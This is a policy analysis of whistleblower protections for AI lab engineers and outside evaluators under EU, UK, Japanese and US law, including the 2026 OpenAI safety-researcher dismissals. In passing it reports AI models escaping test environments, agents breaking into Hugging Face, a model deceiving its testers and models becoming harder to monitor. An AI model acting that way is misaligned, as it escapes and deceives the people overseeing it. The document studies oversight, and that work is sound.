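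In version A of the test case, a company that hides the result from the public may also have failed to reduce the risk or document it properly. An engineer employed in Dublin could report that failure and the attempt to conceal it. If the company told the AI Office the truth and misled only the public, the engineer might have to rely on consumer or financial law, which the Directive also covers.

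In version B, the AI Act gives the engineer more to report than SB 53 does, because it requires the developer to reduce the risk, not just follow its own safety framework. If a model can attack hospital networks and users can easily get around its safeguards, the engineer could reasonably suspect a breach even though the company has kept all its promises. Koivula and Koch give the similar example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity. Many cases that would be version B in California are therefore closer to version A in Europe.

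Some dangers still fall outside the Act's duties:

- The company has taken measures that satisfy the Act, but the engineer thinks it should do more.
- The harm is real but too limited to count as systemic.
- The company put the model on the EU market before August 2, 2025, which generally gives it until August 2, 2027 to comply.
- The company uses the model only internally.

The last gap could be the most serious, since outsiders know least about internal models. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports of risks that come only from internal use. If the company plans to release the model soon, the engineer could report a breach that is very likely to occur. If it has no such plans, the engineer would have to argue that the Act's duties already apply.

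AI models escaped during testing in summer 2026, which has made it urgent to settle whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the European investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic raises this question. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts have doubts about how far the regulators' powers extend. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

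The AI Office has been acting as though it has the necessary powers. It sent model developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office questioned the two companies about the escapes because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the office was preparing formal cases against both companies, which could open that month or in January.

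These investigations could help an engineer before any court rules on them. The Directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a report falls within its scope, and an engineer who reports unsafe testing could point out that the regulator appears to share that belief.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool on November 24, 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it is for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or to a provider of certain AI systems that the office supervises. These people include contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

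Whistleblowers can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. They get a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions and check on progress without giving their name. Follow-up questions are useful because AI evidence often makes little sense until someone explains how the test worked. AIWI, which gave limited advice on the tool's policies, says three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

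Pingen reports that the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, decide within 14 whether it can handle the case, and then give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool opened, nevertheless expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. The AI Office has since committed to the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities.

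The office accepts some reports that the law does not protect. According to AIWI, it invites people to report "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An engineer in version B could therefore report a danger that breaches no rule, and the office could read the report and follow up. But the Directive might not help if the company identified and dismissed the engineer, so the engineer's main protection is anonymity. That may not be enough if only four people saw the test result and the office then asks the company about it.

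People with no professional connection to a company can use a separate complaints tool, but not anonymously. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that these complaints must concern an AI system that the AI Office directly supervises.

The Commission does not state on the whistleblower tool's page how many people have used it, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff trust the tool or whether their reports have led to any investigations.

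### An engineer in San Francisco

The AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in the EU. According to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted in The Next Web, the regulator can act against developers based in the US and can fine a company just for giving misleading answers or blocking a model evaluation. An engineer in San Francisco could therefore give the AI Office information that it has the power to act on.

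Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that whistleblowers can use the AI Office's reporting tool, but the office cannot protect them from retaliation. AIWI says that the EU Whistleblower Directive protects people whose contracts fall under EU law. Koivula and Koch interpret it more broadly, to include people who work in the EU under a foreign contract. An American engineer posted to Paris under an American contract would be protected only under Koivula and Koch's interpretation, while one working in San Francisco under the same contract would not be protected under either.

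American law does little to fill this gap. Sarbanes-Oxley and SB 53 protect external reports only if they go to American authorities. California's section 1102.5 covers violations of American law, and a court might not accept that an EU regulator counts as a government agency under it. The federal trade-secret immunity refers to federal, state and local officials. An engineer who uploads a test log to the AI Office could therefore face a trade-secret claim that they would have avoided by sending the log confidentially to the Attorney General to report a suspected violation.

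In version A, the engineer has a safer option. AIWI notes that American staff may qualify for protection through the SEC if the company materially misled its shareholders, but they must report separately to the SEC. They would not automatically lose that protection by also telling the AI Office. The engineer could first show the evidence to a lawyer, then report to an American authority, and only then decide what to tell the AI Office. In version B, they may have no American protection unless SB 53 covers their job and the danger is catastrophic.

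### Uneven national laws and no rewards

All 27 EU member states have now put the Directive into national law, but the strength of the protection depends on the country, according to a study described in the Government Accountability Project's press release *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026). Only four met the December 2021 deadline, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) considers none of the 27 laws fully compliant. The Commission took countries to court for being late, but as of April 2026 it had taken no enforcement action over the content of their laws.

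Weak national laws are a serious problem because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private employer. If a country's law lists the EU rules it covers and omits the AI Act, the employer could argue that the worker has no claim. The worker could reply that Article 87 of the AI Act applies directly in every member state because the Act is a regulation. According to a JD Supra summary of the Commission's 2024 review, a large majority of countries have extended their protection to other areas of national law, so this problem should not arise everywhere.

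The Directive has no reward scheme like the SEC's. It requires full compensation for the harm a whistleblower suffers, but leaves the details to national law, so an engineer cannot be sure of recovering the value of lost shares. Countries must offer free, independent advice, but financial help is optional. Koivula and Koch report that in Belgium a public institution provides psychological support, legal assistance and help with legal costs.

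NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, has asked the Commission to extend the Directive beyond its listed areas of EU law. The Commission was due to report by December 2025 on how well the Directive works. Its evaluation was still under way in late November 2026, when national experts met in Brussels to discuss the preliminary findings of a supporting study, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission.

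## The United Kingdom, Japan and other countries

The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Whistleblower Directive, so staff at London-based Google DeepMind rely on an older British law. It protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken a rule, and it can protect a worker who reports such a danger to a newspaper. Its main weakness for AI staff is that no regulator on the government's official list of recipients is responsible for frontier models. Japan has passed criminal penalties for retaliation, but its law protects only reports of conduct that other statutes punish.

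### What British workers can report

The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added whistleblower protections to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. They apply in England, Wales and Scotland, while Northern Ireland has its own law. Workers must reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show at least one of the following:

- a criminal offence;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
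- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to any individual's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- sexual harassment, an addition that took effect in April 2026;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

Danger to health or safety is a separate category, so the engineer in version B does not have to find a rule that the company broke. Danger to one person is enough. It is harder for warnings about remote possibilities to qualify, because the worker must believe that the problem exists already or is likely to arise. But the engineer only has to believe that the model is likely to endanger people, not that it is likely to hurt them. A model that gives anyone working instructions for nerve gas arguably endangers people already, even if few users would follow them.

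The wrongdoing does not have to be the employer's own. If criminals are likely to use a model to break into hospital networks, an engineer could report a likely criminal offence. The wrongdoing can also take place abroad and breach foreign law. An engineer in London who learns that colleagues in California have published a false safety report could therefore rely on the company's duties under SB 53. An engineer could rely on duties under the EU's AI Act in the same way.

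The public interest test should rarely be an obstacle to disclosures about serious AI dangers. According to the government's guidance, *Whistleblowing: for prescribed persons* (2026), a tribunal may consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how serious it is, whether it was deliberate and who was responsible. A more important limit is that a disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it, so an engineer who revealed classified details of a defence project could lose protection.

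The law covers more people than ordinary employment law does. It protects agency staff, so an agency tester working for a developer would normally qualify. The human resources body CIPD also lists freelancers as protected, but contractors who run their own business may not meet the definition of a worker. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, wants the law to cover self-employed people, non-executive directors and volunteers, as European law does. Charity trustees have no protection either, as a minister confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Charities* (2026), so a board member of a charity that tests AI models could be left out.

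### Telling the employer, a regulator or the press

The conditions become stricter as the information moves further from the company:

- **Employer or legal adviser.** The worker only has to meet the basic conditions above.
- **Prescribed person.** This is the British term for a receiving authority on the official list. The worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that body's responsibilities.
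- **Anyone else, including a reporter.** The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be seeking personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. They must also meet one of four further conditions.

The first of those conditions is that the worker reasonably expects the employer to punish them for reporting the problem to the employer or a prescribed person. The second is that no prescribed person exists for the problem and the employer would probably hide or destroy the evidence. The third is that the worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person. The last is that the problem is "exceptionally serious".

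An engineer who has told a manager therefore does not have to report to an authority and wait three months before going public, which the EU Directive usually requires. However, a tribunal would consider what the company did about the warning, or could reasonably have been expected to do. Calling a newspaper the next morning would be hard to defend unless the model was about to be released.

The Act does not define "exceptionally serious", so tribunals decide case by case. Expert help with a biological weapon would probably qualify. But a tribunal decides only after the worker has spoken out, and often after they have lost their job.

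The rule against personal gain could exclude someone who sold their story or bet against the company's shares, and it might also exclude the author of a paid memoir like Sarah Wynn-Williams's. A reward paid under a statute does not count as personal gain.

Section 43J voids any agreement between a worker and an employer, including a severance agreement, to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. An agreement like OpenAI's, which banned criticism for life, could not stop a former employee in London from making a protected disclosure to a reporter, though it might still prevent other criticism. A 2026 government consultation on further limits to confidentiality agreements covered only harassment and discrimination, according to a statement published by UK Parliament.

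British law lacks the Directive's broad immunity from lawsuits. Section 43J voids the contractual promise to stay silent, but a company could still sue for misuse of confidential information or trade secrets. The engineer would then have to persuade a judge that the public interest justified the disclosure.

### No listed regulator for frontier models

The government's *Whistleblowing: list of prescribed people and bodies* (2025) includes regulators for water, railways, nuclear sites and many other industries, but none for advanced AI. The engineer would have to fit the danger into the responsibilities of another body, such as:

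- the Health and Safety Executive, for dangers to the public that arise from people's work;
- Ofcom, for online services regulated under the Online Safety Act;
- the Information Commissioner, for misuse of personal data;
- the Competition and Markets Authority, for sales and services that harm consumers;
- the business secretary, for fraud and other misconduct in companies.

In version A, the last two are plausible recipients because the company has misled people. In version B, the Health and Safety Executive is probably the best choice, because training and testing a model is work and the engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the resulting danger falls within the agency's responsibilities. However, its inspectors may not be able to interpret a log of a model deceiving its testers. Members of Parliament can also receive some protected disclosures and could raise the danger publicly,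 but an individual MP cannot order a company to hand over a model.

The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, would understand the evidence much better, but it was not on the November 2025 list. An engineer who went to it without the company's permission would therefore have to meet the same kind of conditions as one who went to a newspaper. The first engineer would find it easier to show that they acted reasonably, though, because tribunals consider who received the information.

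Ministers could fix this without a new Act of Parliament. In 2026 they used secondary legislation to make the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security guards, a prescribed person, as its *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* describes. A developer could also act on its own by authorizing staff, in its whistleblowing procedure, to report to the institute. The law would then treat such a report as one made to the employer, the kind that qualifies most easily for protection.

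Adding the institute to the list would not give it any power over companies. It is not a regulator, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their best models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An engineer might tell it something it could not otherwise learn, but to stop a release it would have to persuade the developer or rely on another public body.

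### Claims after retaliation

Protection starts on the first day of the job. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, workers generally have six months, up from three, to bring a claim to an employment tribunal over dismissal or other retaliation that happened on or after October 1, 2026.

Dismissal is automatically unfair if the protected disclosure was the only or principal reason for it. This test is harder to meet than the contributing-factor test. Wallen Lawson, the paint salesman who won his appeal in California, might well have lost in Britain if a tribunal thought his missed sales targets were the main reason for his dismissal. The employer normally has to show why it dismissed the employee, but employees who have not worked long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim must prove that the disclosure was the main reason.

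The test is easier to meet for demotion and other harm short of dismissal. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer's treatment of the worker. Contractors who count as workers but not employees use this test even when the company ends their contract, so they may have an easier case than dismissed employees.

Employees can also apply for *interim relief*, an order to give them their job back or keep paying them until the tribunal decides the case. They must apply within seven days of dismissal and show that they are likely to win. Few people who have just lost their job can find a lawyer and gather convincing evidence in a week, especially if the company has closed their email account.

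Compensation for a whistleblower's dismissal has no upper limit, so whistleblowers can claim for large losses of pay and perhaps for lost shares. Compensation for most other dismissed workers has been capped, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 removes the cap for ordinary unfair dismissal after six months in the job, according to Littler's *UK Employment Status Shake-Up Proposed*. Once that change applies, an engineer who cannot prove they were dismissed mainly for whistleblowing may still be able to recover large losses by showing that the dismissal was unfair for another reason.

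### Proposed reforms in Britain

Wider reform is still at an early stage. In July 2025 the government published the accounting firm Grant Thornton's review of the law. Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* reports that participants found the legal definitions, such as who counts as a worker, ambiguous, narrow and inconsistently applied. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords, called the review "jaw-dropping" and moved an amendment that would have required ministers to strengthen protection against dismissal (Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025)). The Act that Parliament passed that year added sexual harassment to the list of wrongdoing, and the government left broader questions to a consultation.

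That consultation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), opened on October 12, 2026 and closes on January 8, 2027. Osborne Clarke expects a response in 2027 and notes that the government has set no date for any change. The proposals under consideration include:

- clarifying whether the existing kinds of wrongdoing adequately cover AI risks;
- protecting more groups of people;
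- no longer requiring people who report to a prescribed person to believe that the information is substantially true;
- doubling the time to apply for interim relief, to 14 days;
- requiring private employers with at least 50 staff to maintain whistleblowing procedures and follow up reports.

Clarifying the law on AI risks would help least with physical dangers, which the Act already covers. It could help more with a model that manipulates voters without breaking any law. Relaxing the belief requirement would help with ambiguous test results. At present, an engineer who thinks a result might be a false alarm can safely tell a manager, but may not be protected if they tell a regulator.

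The government also wants the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major economic crime, to pay people for information about fraud, bribery and corruption. The reward would be a share of the company's fine, and people outside the UK could qualify. *'Moral hazard'* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports lawyers' concerns that juries would distrust paid witnesses. One of them, Jo Mackie, called the scheme "fundamentally flawed" because opponents would always question a whistleblower's motives. That is a serious problem when a case depends on one person's word, but less so when the company's own test records prove the deception.

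The consultation does not address the lack of a regulator with power over frontier models. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed whistleblower protection among ten gaps in British AI oversight, alongside access to models and the power to stop dangerous development (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

### Japan's criminal penalties

Japan amended its Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, with the changes due to take effect on December 1, 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Under the amended law, a manager who dismisses or disciplines someone for a protected disclosure can face imprisonment or a fine of ¥300,000. The company can be fined up to ¥30 million, or roughly $200,000, according to DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations*. A frontier developer could easily afford that, so the penalties for individual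 managers are probably the stronger deterrent.

If an employer dismisses or disciplines a worker within a year of a report, the law presumes retaliation. The amendments also void agreements that obstruct lawful reports. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that the amendments also protect freelancers and forbid employers from trying, without good reason, to identify a whistleblower. California's SB 53 does not expressly ban such attempts.

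The Japanese law is much narrower in what it lets people report. A "reportable fact" must involve an offence or other punishable violation under a listed law (Japanese Law Translation, *Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2004; Nishimura & Asahi, 2025). An engineer in Tokyo might be able to report fraud or a consumer offence, but would have nothing to report under the Act if a model was dangerous and no listed law had been broken. Japan's 2025 law on AI does not help much because it set no penalties for developers.

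As in Britain, the required level of belief depends on who receives the report. Workers who report internally need only think that a reportable fact has occurred or is about to occur. Reports to the press can also be protected, but under stricter conditions.

### The laws compared

The table covers the main whistleblower statutes in each place. "Lawful danger" means a danger that breaks no rule, as in version B.

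| Law | Covers lawful danger? | Covers contractors? | Protects reports to the press? | Who must prove why the employer acted? | Offers a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | No | Employees of a listed company's contractors | No | Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the worker shows a contributing factor, then the employer must rebut the claim | Yes, from the SEC |
| California | Only catastrophic danger, for covered employees | Generally no | No | The worker shows a contributing factor, then the employer must rebut the claim | No |
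| New York | Yes, if substantial and specific | Many | No | Worker | No |
| Illinois | Yes, if substantial and specific | Generally no | Unclear, and only for breaches of SB 315 | Worker | No |
| EU | No, but the AI Act makes many dangers breaches | Yes | Yes, on conditions | Employer | No |
| UK | Yes | Some | Yes, on conditions | Usually the employer | No, but proposed for economic crime |
| Japan | No | Yes, freelancers | Yes, on conditions | Employer, for dismissal or discipline within a year | No |

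General health and safety laws give broader protection than AI laws do to people who report dangerous but lawful practices. The laws in New York, Illinois and Britain use wording that can cover an AI model as easily as a contaminated water supply. California's AI law defines catastrophe narrowly, which gives developers more certainty.

Britain is the only place in the table where the law can protect someone who tells a newspaper about a danger that breaks no law. It could protect an engineer at Google DeepMind in London who told a reporter about such a danger, while a colleague in California who found the same danger might have no protection even for telling the state's Attorney General. If the company dismissed both engineers for reports that the law did cover, the Californian would usually find it easier to prove retaliation.

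Rewards normally come out of the penalty a company pays. The SEC's programme and the proposed British scheme both depend on successful enforcement. If a danger breaks no rule, there is no fine, so neither scheme could pay the engineer in version B, even if the warning prevented a disaster.

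## Evaluators with inside access, and the staff who talk to them

Most whistleblower laws protect people from their own employer. This leaves a gap for evaluators, because the developer they might report does not employ them but can punish them by ending their access. The developer's own staff are usually not protected when they tell an evaluator about a danger, even if talking to the evaluator is part of their job. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom said the company had objected to their contact with outside safety groups.

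### What evaluators agree to

An evaluator sees things that a developer normally keeps secret, such as unreleased models, test logs and internal incident records. In return, the evaluator promises confidentiality and often lets the developer review what it writes. They rarely publish their agreement, so outsiders learn its terms mainly from remarks in evaluators' reports.

Some terms give the developer more control than others. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. Under a 2026 arrangement with METR, Anthropic could redact non-public information. A right to approve the whole report is more worrying because a company could use it to suppress an unwelcome conclusion, whereas redactions hide the evidence but still let readers see what the evaluator concluded.

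Access may also be brief. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine internal records. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers called their investigation "brief" in their report, and many people in the field want evaluators to have more access.

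Gitau and colleagues note that evaluators often test models under a partnership with the developer rather than a paid contract. Working unpaid makes an evaluator more independent, but if the developer ends the partnership, the evaluator has no lost fees to sue for.

### Why evaluators' staff fall outside most laws

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers a developer's employees and independent contractors. A researcher at an evaluator is neither, since at most the evaluator itself is the contractor. Gitau and colleagues give examples of what the bill would miss. Such a researcher might discover that a developer publishes only its favorable results, or that it designed a test to make a model look less capable than it is. The researcher might also see the developer mislead a regulator or release a model despite serious warnings.

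Existing American statutes have similar gaps:

- New York's section 740 covers dangerous practices of the worker's own employer, so it would not cover a researcher at an evaluator who reports a developer.
- California's SB 53 protects only the developer's employees, after lawmakers removed evaluators from the bill.
- California's section 1102.5 does not require the violation to be the employer's own. It could help a METR researcher in Berkeley if METR dismissed them for reporting a developer to a government agency.
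- Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's contractors, but an unpaid evaluator may not count as a contractor.

Even where these laws apply, they deal with harm to a person's job. A developer that wants to punish an evaluator is more likely to stop sharing models with it, and none of these statutes clearly treats that as retaliation.

Two federal protections apply regardless of employer: the trade-secret immunity for confidential reports to officials, and the SEC's rule against impeding reports to the agency. Suppose a researcher at an evaluator, rather than the developer's engineer, finds the dangerous result in the test case. In version A, where the published safety report conceals the result, the researcher could confidentially give the evidence to the Attorney General or the SEC without trade-secret liability. In version B, where the company has broken no clear rule, neither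 protection applies and the confidentiality agreement probably binds the researcher. The evaluator could lose its access in either version.

EU law is better suited to this situation. The Whistleblower Directive covers the staff of contractors and suppliers, and it extends the ban on retaliation to organizations that a whistleblower works for. Its examples of retaliation include ending a contract for goods or services early. If a developer cut off an evaluator in Paris after one of the evaluator's researchers reported a breach of the AI Act, the evaluator could therefore argue that the developer had acted unlawfully. The developer might reply that it had provided access only as a favor, but the Directive's list of examples is not exhaustive, so withdrawing that access could still count as retaliation.

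### When a developer's staff talk to an evaluator

Most evaluators are private, so they cannot be receiving authorities. They also do not fit easily among the people inside a company who can receive a protected disclosure. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, refers to a "person working for the employer" who has authority to investigate. A court might read those words to include an outside investigator hired by the company, but an engineer would be unwise to depend on that reading.

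European developers can do much to protect staff who talk to evaluators. The EU Directive lets a company use an outside organization to run its internal reporting channel, and British law protects reports to anyone the employer's whistleblowing procedure authorizes. A developer could give its evaluator either role. Otherwise, an engineer who goes to an evaluator is in much the same legal position as one who goes to any other outsider.

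### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang, a program manager, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute.

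On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed giving evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and the others concerned technical controls, internal monitoring and board oversight. The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

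OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after the signing, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by whistleblower advocates. *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the news on October 1, reported that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (summarized in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

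On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Each also posted an account on X, and each describes being given a different reason.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had done wrong or when, and he received nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says the company was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

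Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models *monitorable*, meaning that humans can follow a model's written reasoning well enough to catch misbehavior. He said that on his exit call, a manager or other representative told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

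Wang said the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed her access when she asked. The letter says she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The letter also denied that any of them had leaked information for a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They asked the company to keep its promises to evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

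OpenAI responded on October 9 that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Chan reported that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations.

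On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman asking what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also wanted a promise that the company would not fire staff for sharing safety information. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

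The lawmakers asked for answers by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. The researchers do not appear to have sued or settled by early December, though a settlement could be confidential.

### What a court would need to know

If the three worked in California, they could use the state's contributing-factor test, but they would first have to identify a protected disclosure. Their conversations with METR or Redwood probably do not qualify as one, so their best evidence may be what they told people inside OpenAI.

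Korbak would have a stronger claim if he had told a manager that the company was misleading the public about the incident or breaking its own safety framework. Balesni was in touch with board members and executives, some of whom were probably permitted recipients. But building a model that is harder to monitor is not in itself illegal, so he would need to connect his concern to a promise in OpenAI's framework or to a catastrophic danger under SB 53. Wang's account of the email does not describe a disclosure, so she would have to point to another report.

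California's presumption of retaliation could help with timing, because a dismissal around October 1 falls within 90 days of any protected report made since early July. That period covers the whole Hugging Face investigation.

A court would need answers to at least these questions:

- What did each researcher share? Because of section 1102.5's trade-secret exception, a model's design would be very different from an opinion about a risk.
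- Who received it? METR, Redwood, another developer and a manager do not have the same legal status.
- Who had authorized the contact? A manager's message approving it would help the researcher, as would evidence that colleagues did the same thing without punishment.
- Did the information report a violation or a danger? Explaining to METR how to read a log may be essential to an investigation without reporting any wrongdoing.
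- What did the people who ordered the dismissals know about any such report?

OpenAI might argue that the researchers used disappearing messages on Signal to hide something, while the researchers could answer that many people use them for ordinary privacy. If the messages are gone, the researchers may also have lost their best proof that they shared nothing confidential. OpenAI had let Redwood examine records, but that did not necessarily authorize every OpenAI employee to discuss them with Redwood's staff.

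### Secrecy and candid contact

OpenAI has good reasons to control what its staff tell evaluators. METR works with several competing developers, so a careless remark about one company's training methods could reach another. Records of a break-in may also help someone repeat it, or expose weaknesses in the victim's systems. If staff share information through private chats, the company cannot tell what they have disclosed or correct a mistake.

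An evaluator that hears only from approved contacts may not know which records to request. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI did not mention those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31. An evaluator that relied on the company's official account might not have learned of them.

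The best arguments for secrecy concern technical details such as model weights, training methods and security flaws. They are much weaker for a statement that a test was badly designed or that managers ignored a warning. A company can restrict those details and still let staff speak freely about whether its safety work is adequate.

### Ways to protect evaluators and their contacts

**Written authority to share.** A developer could give staff a short document naming the evaluators they may speak to, what they must not reveal, and whom to ask when unsure. It could also promise not to dismiss anyone for a good-faith mistake in following those rules. This would cost little, require no new law, and address the researchers' complaint that staff had to guess what they were allowed to share. But a company could write the rules narrowly, or change them after an embarrassing report. The evaluator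 could guard against that by insisting that its own agreement include a right to interview staff privately.

**Protected status for evaluators.** Gitau and colleagues propose that the federal bill cover any person to whom a developer gives access to a non-public model or safety information under a written agreement. "Person" would include organizations, as it does in the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The ban on retaliation would also apply to any entity whose written contract lets it influence the person's work for the developer, whether or not it pays them. If a complaint to the Labor Department is unsuitable, an evaluator could go straight to federal court.

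This approach has a precedent in federal law, which since 2013 has protected employees of government contractors and grantees who report wrongdoing, even though the government does not employ them. The proposed wording could also cover a business customer testing an unreleased model, but that seems a minor drawback if the wording protects only reports made to permitted recipients about violations and serious dangers.

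Finding a useful remedy is harder. Double back pay is worth nothing to an evaluator that worked for free. A court could order the developer to restore access, but an evaluator can learn little from a company that cooperates unwillingly. Requiring the developer to tell a regulator when and why it ends an evaluator's access might deter retaliation better than damages would.

This proposal protects evaluators who report a developer, but not staff who talk to evaluators, so it would not by itself help Korbak or Balesni. To protect those staff, lawmakers would have to make evaluators permitted recipients of their disclosures. They would also need to decide which organizations qualify, perhaps by approving those with secure systems and no financial interest in the result. Otherwise, a rival's consultant could claim to be an evaluator and invite staff to hand over secrets.

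An access agreement could guarantee the evaluator's right to publish its conclusion and to describe how much evidence the developer removed. The developer could still redact trade secrets and dangerous details, and a neutral reviewer could settle disputes. Such an agreement would have let Anthropic protect its research methods while giving readers some check on whether its redactions were necessary. However, developers might respond by sharing less, which they can do as long as access is voluntary.

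The White House accord does not remove that risk. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments with deadlines protects staff who speak to an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but her question is fair because each company chooses its own auditor. The companies still have to agree terms with those auditors, so they could add private staff interviews and a right to publish before Congress acts.

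## Independent researchers: terms of service, computer-crime law and safe harbours

If an independent researcher breaches a company's terms of service by testing its public chatbot, the company's easiest response is to close the researcher's account, and no US law clearly prevents that. Computer-crime and copyright claims are harder for the company to win, as long as the researcher uses their own account and does not bypass a technical barrier.

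### Closed accounts and breach of contract

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and found that the leading companies' terms prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws, such as a model's willingness to produce abusive images or misinformation. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel and colleagues, 2025) adds that some terms ban "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection. The ban on automatic data collection, read broadly, would cover a script that asks a chatbot the same question a thousand times.

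According to OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, and may suspend or terminate an account. A researcher who asks a model about poisons to test its safety can look much like a user who intends to poison someone.

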